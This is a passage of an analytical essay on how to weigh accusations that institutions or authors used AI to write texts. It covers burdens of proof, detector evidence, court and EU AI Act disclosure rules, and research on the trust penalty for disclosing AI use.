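Some critics treat a publisher's reaction as evidence. A reader quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) found the case against *Shy Girl* convincing because Ballard had made an admission and the publisher had dropped the book. The same reader rejected a Pangram-based accusation against another novel, *Daggermouth*, where there had been no admission or cancellation. The admission is good evidence, but the cancellation adds little because a publisher may drop a book just to avoid a scandal.

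Each premise is at least partly right, but together they support only a duty to produce records and a lower standard of proof for some institutions. They don't justify reversing the burden of proof. A full reversal would also let anyone demand records about any document without offering evidence, so a ministry with 10,000 documents online might have to account for all of them.

### Four objections

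It is hard for an institution to prove that nobody used AI. A ministry can show that its approved chatbot logged no relevant requests, but not that no employee used AI on a phone at home. Staff also leave, and older drafts disappear. This is a strong reason not to require such proof, but a weaker reason not to require an account of what the staff did, such as who wrote the first draft, when, and in which program. The institution can answer "we don't know" where that is true. The Ninth Circuit told the lawyers who denied using AI that admitting uncertainty is part of being candid.

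**Drafts may be private or privileged.** A government lawyer's advice, a judge's discussions with clerks and an unpublished manuscript deserve protection. But an institution can often give a useful answer without publishing drafts, by releasing the file's dates, listing the tools that staff used, or letting an independent examiner inspect the originals, as the Caine Prize did. American lawyers who withhold privileged documents in a lawsuit normally have to list them and explain why, and an institution could do the same.

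An accusation usually harms the person whose name is on the document more than the institution. Schnell lost his post at Dartmouth over his own articles. In a small press office, readers can guess who wrote even an unsigned statement. An institution should therefore answer for itself where it can, without naming junior employees. An accuser should say "the ministry" unless the person's identity matters, as a minister's usually does.

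US courts presume that officials have carried out their duties properly unless there is clear evidence that they haven't. The Supreme Court stated this presumption of regularity in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). Judges are also reluctant to question officials about how they reached a decision. An agency that refused to explain its drafting could often rely on the presumption and this reluctance in court.

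The presumption guides judges, and newspaper readers need not adopt it. It also concerns improper conduct, so evidence of AI use doesn't conflict with it where the rules allow AI. And evidence can overcome it. *National Archives v. Favish* (2004) concerned a request for death-scene photographs under the Freedom of Information Act. The Supreme Court held that someone seeking private material to expose official wrongdoing must offer more than a bare suspicion, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that the wrongdoing might have occurred. That is a sensible test for accusations of AI use as well.

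### Borrowing the steps of employment law

American discrimination cases raised a similar problem decades ago. An employer knows why it rejected an applicant and seldom admits to a bad reason. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out steps that let an applicant start with indirect evidence:

1. The applicant shows the basic facts that make discrimination plausible, for instance that they belonged to a protected group and were qualified, and that the employer rejected them and kept looking.
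2. The employer must then produce evidence of a legitimate reason, such as a better candidate. It doesn't have to persuade the court that this was the real reason.
3. The applicant tries to prove that the stated reason is a pretext and that the employer discriminated.

The applicant bears the burden of proof throughout, and only the burden of production shifts. If the employer gives no reason, the applicant wins, provided the court accepts the facts from the first step. If the employer gives a false reason, the court may infer discrimination but does not have to, as the Supreme Court held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993).

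In the Norwegian case, a critic would first identify the answers and the rule or promise that AI drafting broke, and then offer credible evidence. A single Pangram score on a short answer is not enough, particularly since there are few independent tests of detectors in Norwegian. Pangram also advises against scanning template-based writing, which many official answers resemble. Scores indicating AI use across hundreds of recent answers would be enough if Pangram flagged few or no answers from before ChatGPT.

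The ministry would then have to give a specific reply. It might say that advisers had written the answers and used a language model to check the grammar, and release the logs or drafts for a sample that the critic chose. "We take accuracy seriously" would not be specific enough, and neither would the Commonwealth Foundation's first reply, which relied on asking the writers again. The foundation's second reply would have moved the dispute to the third step, where its critics would have had to show that the drafts were false or incomplete. They couldn't do that without seeing the drafts, so an independent examiner would have made the step fairer to everyone.

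No court enters a default judgment when an institution refuses to answer a public accusation, so readers have to decide what the silence means. Suppose that 60 percent of institutions that broke the rule would refuse, and that 30 percent of innocent ones would too, on their lawyers' advice. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises a 49 percent probability that the institution broke the rule to about 66 percent. Silence is therefore evidence against the institution, but not proof. A false explanation is usually stronger evidence, since innocent institutions have less reason to invent one. But they do make honest mistakes, and a press office may repeat what a contractor told it, so a wrong answer deserves a follow-up question before it is counted against the institution.

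People who think no detector score should count against anyone can object that having to produce drafts is already a punishment. After the Caine Prize cleared him, Kundizeza said that the allegation "was not necessary in the first place". Some people on social media asked whether accusers were unfairly targeting Black authors. The remedy is to set in advance the threshold for demanding an answer, apply it to everyone, and raise it for individuals, who have fewer records and more to lose. People who trust detectors would lose little, because a ministry would still have to answer a flag from a well-tested detector.

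The model depends on a power that critics lack and can't acquire. In employment law, a court can compel both sides to hand over documents. If a ministry refuses to disclose its records, a critic can only publish the refusal, file a records request or ask a member of parliament to press the question.

### Before publishing an accusation

An accuser can do a good deal to avoid a false or unfair accusation, and most of it takes a day or two.

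1. **Find the rule.** Look up what the institution or outlet allowed, as critics of Hausmann and Stankova should have done. If no rule, contract or promise applied, the story may be about whether people should know, but it isn't about a breach.
2. **Scan the complete text.** Keep the file, the date, the detector's name and version, and the way it counts "mixed" text. Lovelace's newsletter tested only the opening paragraphs of Nazir's story.
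3. **Test the older work.** Run the archive test on comparable documents from before ChatGPT, and publish the result alongside the accusation. Kejera objects that critics scanned every Commonwealth winner without the authors' permission. That objection carries less weight for a ministry's public reports.
4. **Look for evidence that doesn't depend on style.** Check the references and the links. Stay with the document, too. Lovelace's newsletter also ran Nazir's photograph through an image detector, which rated it 99.9 percent likely to be AI-generated, but a generated portrait doesn't show who wrote the story.
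5. **Ask for comment.** Send the institution and any named person the full results, with enough time to search their files. Ask who wrote the text, what software they used, including for dictation or translation, and which records they could show. *The Atlantic* contacted all three accused writers and heard from one, Sharon Aruparayil. She denied using AI at any stage and said she had time-stamped drafts but would not share them. Reporting both facts was fair, because a writer may have good reasons to keep drafts from a reporter. The foundation later cleared her.
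6. **Claim only what the evidence supports.** State the score, the control, the reply and the detector's known errors close together, and keep the headline as modest as the article.

A careful paragraph about the Norwegian answers might read (figures invented): "We ran 400 answers from this year through Pangram 4.1, which flagged 60. It flagged 2 of 400 from 2019 to 2021. Independent tests of the program in Norwegian are limited, and we can't say which of the 60 a model wrote or whether it only edited them. The ministry says its advisers may use a language model for proofreading." A headline reading "Ministers let chatbots answer parliament" would claim more than this evidence supports.

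The accuser should also decide whether to publish at all. Reijers (2026), in *Pangram Overreach and the Context of Truth-finding*, argues that the setting matters more than the detector's accuracy. He imagines a parent who builds a program that catches exam cheats. In one version, the parent gives it to the teacher, who talks to the class and solves the problem. In the other, the parent starts policing schools worldwide, including in places they know nothing about. A private letter to an editor may be enough for a first-time writer, while an unexplained change in how ministers answer parliament is plainly news.

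An accusation can harm the accused before they can reply. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that writers fear losing work and reputation before they can prove a detector wrong. An accuser who learns that an inquiry has cleared the accused should say so near the top of the original article, because people will keep finding the accusation through search engines.

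## Disclosure rules and the evidence they create

A reporter who suspects that a chatbot wrote a minister's answer can ask the ministry, but the ministry usually has no duty to reply. A disclosure rule could require officials to state at the top of any answer that they used AI to write it. An answer without that statement would then amount to a claim that nobody used AI, and the accuser's question would become whether that claim is true. The accuser would still have to prove that AI was used, but the other three claims in the accusation would be settled, because the rule defines the breach, anyone can see that the statement is missing, and the ministry is responsible for what it publishes.

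### Four levels of evidence

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia grade the evidence in such cases by how much of the work it reveals.

| Level | What the decision-maker has | What is left to infer |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The document alone | Nearly everything about how someone made it |
| E1 | The document and a structured disclosure | Whether the disclosure is true and complete |
| E2 | Those, plus file history and records from approved tools | What happened outside those tools |
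| E3 | A substantially observed workflow | Very little |

A ministry might let staff polish reports with AI but not draft them. At E0, a Pangram flag raises the probability that a model drafted a report from 50 percent to only about 55 percent, as with the reworded abstracts. At E1, the ministry declares that a model corrected the grammar. If 95 percent of officials who only polished their reports would declare this, and so would 60 percent of those who had a model draft them, the probability of drafting falls to about 43 percent, so the declaration alone does little to settle the question.

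The next thing to ask for is an earlier draft, because a report that a model merely corrected must have one. If 90 percent of honest officials could produce a draft and 10 percent of the others could fake one, the probability that a model drafted the report drops to 8 percent when the ministry produces a draft and rises to 87 percent when it can't.

At E2, the log of the ministry's own chatbot would show whether the official pasted in 3,000 words for correction or typed two lines and asked for a report. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that a detector also becomes more useful here. If staff may use AI only through the approved tool, a flagged report with no matching log entry suggests that someone used an unapproved tool.

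Most declarations rate no higher than E1. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) includes an unusually careful declaration, with a table of every role that models played, including drafting and editing. Its author takes responsibility for the text but releases no prompts, outputs or logs, so readers must take the table on trust. Researchers who helped to design disclosure forms for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) called the practice an "honour" system for this reason. One said they would "keep it high level", and another said they would mention AI only if the use was substantial.

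Universities often check for undisclosed AI use by talking to the student. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) reviewed 55 institutional policies on generative AI, mostly British, and found that 21 relied on oral or process verification. Staff practice may differ from these written policies.

### Court rules that ask different questions

Since September 2024, lawyers in the federal court for northern Texas have had to disclose on the first page of a brief if they prepared it with generative AI. Under the Northern District of Texas' *2024 Local Rules Amendments* (2024), a party who files a brief without the disclosure certifies that no part of it was prepared with generative AI. The judge can order the party to identify the AI-assisted parts. This rule required the disclosures in the Texas voting prosecution.

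The court defines generative AI by what a tool can do, so a lawyer who has ChatGPT fix the commas apparently has to disclose it. A detector's difficulty in separating drafting from editing therefore matters much less, since either would make the certificate false. But the rule may also cover a legal database that summarizes cases in response to a question, which a lawyer might use without thinking of it as AI.

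In October 2025, Judge Ed Kinkeade enforced the rule against a Dallas lawyer, Javier Perez, for nondisclosure rather than a fake citation. He found that Perez had used generative AI on a response to a summary judgment motion without disclosing it (Northern District of Texas' *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025)). He also held that Perez had broken Rule 11, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025).

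The Texas AI disclosure rule covers only briefs. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) describes a self-represented man who could not have broken the rule even if AI had written his complaint. The rule also doesn't require anyone to keep prompts or drafts, so a lawyer may have only memory to rely on if the judge asks about specific parts of a brief.

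The neighboring Eastern District of Texas instead left the use of AI to the lawyer's professional judgment and warned that the tools may produce factual and legal errors. In 2025 it planned an amendment because more filers were failing to check the tools' output, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. The court emphasized verification and that Rule 11 applies however someone prepares a filing. Under this approach, the evidence that matters is a false citation.

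A Northern District of Georgia *Standing Order* (2025) is stricter than either. Anyone who uses AI "in any capacity" to prepare a document for the court must name the tool and certify, under penalty of perjury, that they reviewed the result independently. An accuser could attack the declaration by showing that the filer used a tool they didn't name or never did the review.

The wording of a certificate can also make it nearly useless as evidence. Judge Brantley Starr, who sits in northern Texas, had lawyers certify either that AI would draft no part of a filing or that a human would check whatever it drafted (Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*). The lawyer signs the same sentence in both cases, so proof of AI use doesn't show that the certificate was false. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a better version in 2023, which listed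 the two possibilities as separate statements so that a lawyer would have had to choose one (The Texas Lawbook). The court dropped the proposal in 2024.

Mandatory declarations are still in the minority. A tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray labels 190 entries as requiring disclosure or verification, 479 as suggesting caution and 5 as prohibiting AI. These rules apply to the people who file documents, not to judges, so none of them would have required Judge Henry Wingate to mention his clerk's use of Perplexity.

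### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the widest disclosure duty for published text, and the heaviest fines. Under Article 50(4), a "deployer", meaning a person or organization that uses an AI system in its work, must label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it.

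Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), these words cover an AI-written weather warning on a public agency's social media and a listed company's report to investors. The words do not cover internal documents, professional correspondence or a consultant's advice to a client, because these are not published.

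The exception applies only if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance and, at a minimum, checks the facts. A spelling check, a cursory approval or an editorial policy alone isn't enough. The exception lapses if a model makes substantive changes after the sign-off. The name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to find.

A ministry can therefore publish a press release written entirely by a model without labeling it, provided that a competent official checks the text and the ministry takes responsibility for it. A detector score of 100 percent would not show a breach, because the accuser would have to show that nobody reviewed the text properly. A false reference, like those in the MAHA report, is much better evidence of that than a detector score, though it isn't proof, since real reviewers miss errors.

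The guidelines also treat the organization as the deployer, not the employee who typed the prompt, and it remains the deployer when freelancers work under its control. A company that commissions an advertisement but has no say in how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. When a consultant uses AI to draft a report for a ministry, the consultant has given private advice to a client, and a ministry that then publishes the report may never have used AI. It isn't clear that either would have to label the report for readers.

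Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since July 27, postponed much of the rest of the Act but changed little in Article 50. It gave companies whose generative systems were already on the market until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to their output, a separate duty under Article 50(2), but gave deployers no extra time to start labelling text. Text published before August 2 needs no label, but text generated before that date and published after it does, so an accuser has to check the publication date.

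The marks may eventually supply better evidence than a detector can. A voluntary code of practice commits signatories to digitally signed metadata and invisible watermarks. The Commission and its advisory board have judged the code adequate, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) notes that the code leaves forensic detection, which works without any mark, optional because it isn't mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. That judgment covers images, audio and video as well as text, so it doesn't contradict the good results for long English prose. However, tools that only do standard editing are exempt from marking, and a mark can show that content is artificial but not who made it, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*.

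National market surveillance authorities enforce the labelling duty, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees EU institutions and can fine them up to €750,000. Each member state decides whether and how much its own public bodies can be fined, so a ministry that breaks the rule might face no fine in some countries.

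Deployers are expected to be able to show how they comply, and the Commission warns that those who don't sign the code may get more requests for information. In effect, the institution bears a burden of production. Article 50 doesn't require it to keep a record of the review, but a sensible press office would note who checked each text, when, and against what.

### Registers of government AI, and a journal's rule

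Some governments publish lists of the AI they use. A 2020 executive order first required US federal agencies to compile inventories, and the Advancing American AI Act wrote the requirement into law in 2022. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on AI, M-25-21, requires agencies to update and publish their inventories at least once a year, with exceptions such as national security systems. An entry describes a use of AI, such as sorting benefit claims, but doesn't list the documents produced with it. The guidance for the 2024 inventories also let agencies leave out individual entries for unmodified commercial products that staff use for routine office work.

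The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to describe a tool, its purpose, its data and the people who oversee it. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, so it does not cover an adviser's use of a general chatbot to draft a speech.

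In November 2023, the *Science* journals adopted a policy allowing AI help with writing if authors reported it in the cover letter and acknowledgments, and gave the full prompt, the tool and its version in the methods section. An editor can rerun the prompt, but the model may give a different answer. Springer Nature exempted AI copy editing from its disclosure rule. According to Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, Amazon's self-publishing service similarly asks authors to declare AI-generated content but not AI-assisted content.

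| Regime | Trigger | Form | Records required | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | AI text on matters of public interest, unless a human reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility | Visible label | None specified for the review | National authorities, or the data protection supervisor for EU bodies | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover; €750,000 for EU bodies |
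| Northern District of Texas | Any generative AI used to prepare a brief | First-page heading; silence certifies no use | None, but the judge can ask which parts | The judge | Court sanctions |
| Eastern District of Texas, original rule | None | None | None | The judge | Rule 11 sanctions for what the filing gets wrong |
| US federal inventories | An agency's use of AI, with exceptions | Public list, updated yearly | The entry itself | The White House budget office | No fine |
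| UK recording standard | Tools that influence decisions or deal with the public | Public record | The record itself | Central government | No fine |
| *Science* journals, 2023 policy | AI help with research or writing | Cover letter, acknowledgments, methods | Full prompt, tool, version | Editors | Rejection, correction or retraction |

Almost none of these rules cover ordinary drafting by officials. The EU rule excludes letters and internal memos, and exempts public statements that an official has properly checked. The registers list tools, not individual texts, and the court rules apply only in court. A critic who finds that a model wrote a ministry's letter to a constituent will seldom be able to cite a broken disclosure law, and will have to look for a breach of an internal policy, a contract or a public promise. That may be the right result for a letter confirming an appointment, but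 it is harder to defend for one that refuses a request and purports to give an official's reasons.

### What disclosure costs the discloser

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments on what people think of someone who admits using AI. Participants judged professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds, and consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. By the count in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, more than 5,000 people took part. AZ Big Media's *Researchers discover disclosing AI usage can backfire* gives some of the effects:

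- Students' trust fell by 16 percent when a professor disclosed using AI for grading.
- Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18 percent when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent.

Softer wording did not remove the penalty, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who liked technology and thought AI accurate still reacted, but less strongly. The most important result for accusations is that exposure by a third party damaged trust more than disclosure did.

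*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, used written scenarios to find out why disclosing AI use lowers trust. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed and then less authentic, so participants trusted them less. A replication found the same pattern.

Other researchers have also found penalties for disclosing AI use. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a message and varied who had supposedly written it. People thought less of it whether they were told AI had written all of it or only assisted. A magazine summary, *The authenticity penalty*, describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants in which readers rated creative writing lower when it was labelled as AI-made. *Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated* (2025) reports an experiment with 304 people in which disclosure in an advertisement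 reduced trust in the organization behind it, although it also made people more alert to persuasion, which in turn raised trust somewhat.

The contrary results mostly concern the text rather than its author. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) summarizes a study of research abstracts, *LLM or Human?* (2026), in which readers rated abstracts labelled as human-written and AI-edited highest for clarity, and those labelled as fully AI-written lowest for quality and trust. Readers who saw no label speculated about where the text came from, while a label removed that uncertainty and increased trust. Trusting News surveyed news audiences for *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, and more than 40 percent of those who use AI at least weekly said that a disclosure made them more likely to trust the story. People's behavior may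 differ from the trust they report, but frequent users of AI do seem easier to reassure.

The amount of detail in a disclosure also affects how readers respond. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news stories with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. The detailed disclosure lowered trust scores and subscriptions, while the one-line disclosure had about the same results as no disclosure. Readers checked sources most often after the detailed version, which the public should welcome even if editors might not.

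This puts an institution in a difficult position, because a declaration needs detail to be checkable. A reasonable solution is to print one line on the document and keep the full account on file, available to auditors and courts and through records requests.

AI models now read disclosure statements too. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no sign that AI reviewers marked down papers that declared AI assistance. Some penalized papers whose experiments an AI agent had run under the authors' review, and all penalized papers that declared AI had done everything. A journal that uses AI reviewers and requires disclosure could test its system by changing only the disclosure statement and checking whether the decision changes.

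### Why people conceal

Let D be the trust that an author loses by disclosing, E what the author loses if somebody else exposes the AI use, and q the probability of exposure. An author who cared about nothing else would disclose only if

q × E > D.

Schilke and Reimann's results imply that the penalty for being exposed (E) is larger than the penalty for disclosing (D). If E is twice D, concealment is still the better choice unless the chance of exposure is above one half. If only one concealer in 20 gets caught, E has to be more than 20 times D to make disclosure the better choice. The chance of exposure is low when the only evidence is a finished text, because someone can paraphrase it or run it through a humanizer. This may be one reason newspapers rarely disclose AI use.

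Disclosure rules do the most harm to people who follow them. Schilke and Reimann warn that a penalty for disclosing AI use can encourage concealment and hurt people who comply, even when their work is just as good. The University of Arizona's article *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* leaves open whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

Plenty of non-disclosure involves no such calculation. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites a survey of 777 researchers in which the likely reasons were that people had judged their own use appropriate and that using AI had become normal. A bigger fine won't change the behavior of people who think they have nothing to declare, but a clearer rule with examples of what does and doesn't count might.

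### Proposals to make honesty pay

The inequality suggests changing the chance of exposure, the harm from exposure and the disadvantages of disclosing. The first two have received most of the attention.

**Keeping prompts and drafts.** Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want each journal or conference to state in its policy which traces it collects, how long it keeps them and who may see them. A ministry could do the same for the documents it publishes, and keep the first human draft, the prompts and answers from its approved chatbot, and a record of who checked the final version. That would move most disputes from E1 to E2. Recording everything would be a mistake, because people need room to think badly in their first drafts. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia write that a venue which logs reviewers' keystrokes "has traded one governance failure for another".

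An independent auditor could draw published documents at random and compare their declarations with the records. Suppose a ministry publishes 1,000 reports a year without any AI declaration, 5 percent of them needed one, and the auditor checks 60. The chance of finding at least one false omission is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, so the public can learn a lot about the ministry from a small audit. The audit does less to deter any one official, whose report has only a 6 percent chance of selection. Exposure must do the official about 17 times as much harm as disclosure before honesty is the better choice.

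Parts of this already exist in law, but they apply to other targets. Since July 2026 the EU's AI Office can order companies to keep documents and can appoint independent auditors. These powers mainly cover very large online platforms and companies that build both a model and the product based on it, not a ministry that uses ChatGPT. National authorities would need new legislation to get equivalent routine powers over what institutions publish.

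**Safe harbours.** A safe harbour protects people from punishment if they meet set conditions. None of the regimes in the table has one for honest disclosure. The EU comes closest, because it is willing to count the commitments of those who sign its code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A university or publisher could promise that a declaration made before anyone complains will never count as evidence of misconduct if the use was allowed, and will reduce the penalty if it wasn't. The promise should not cover a false declaration, invented content or the upload of confidential material. It should reduce the penalty for a banned use without cancelling it, because otherwise an author could repeatedly break the *Financial Times* code without punishment by declaring the use each time.

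A safe harbour can remove official punishment but can't control what readers think, so it lowers only part of D. It would help most inside institutions, where junior officials fear their managers more than the public.

### When almost everyone uses AI

Disclosure of AI use may become meaningless. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89 percent of recent biomedical papers used AI, so a disclosure raises the probability that a given paper did only from 89 percent to 100. If word processors and search engines have AI built in, a rule like the one in northern Texas will eventually put the same disclosure heading on every brief, and judges will stop reading it.

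A signature already makes a named person responsible for a filing, as the Ninth Circuit's *LNU* decision showed. Disclosure is usually defended on the same ground, but if responsibility were its only purpose, courts could drop it and enforce the signature, as the Eastern District of Texas more or less does. The EU's exception for reviewed text rests on a similar idea.

Relying on a signature works less well outside the courts, for a minister's answer or a visa decision, because a signature shows who is answerable but not whether anyone considered the case. In these settings, a general statement that "AI was used" helps little, but a specific one helps a lot even if every ministry uses AI every day, because ministries will differ in what they let it do.

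*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a "Replicant Effect", in which readers penalize AI text when they believe that only some of what they see is AI-made. If AI use became universal and readers came to assume it, disclosing it might therefore carry little penalty. However, Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty held even when people knew about the AI use, which is a reason for doubt.

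A useful declaration for a ministry might read: "An adviser wrote the first draft. A model shortened it. The head of the pensions unit checked every figure against the department's data." The ministry's records could show whether each sentence is true, and if a figure turns out to be wrong, a reader knows whom to ask.
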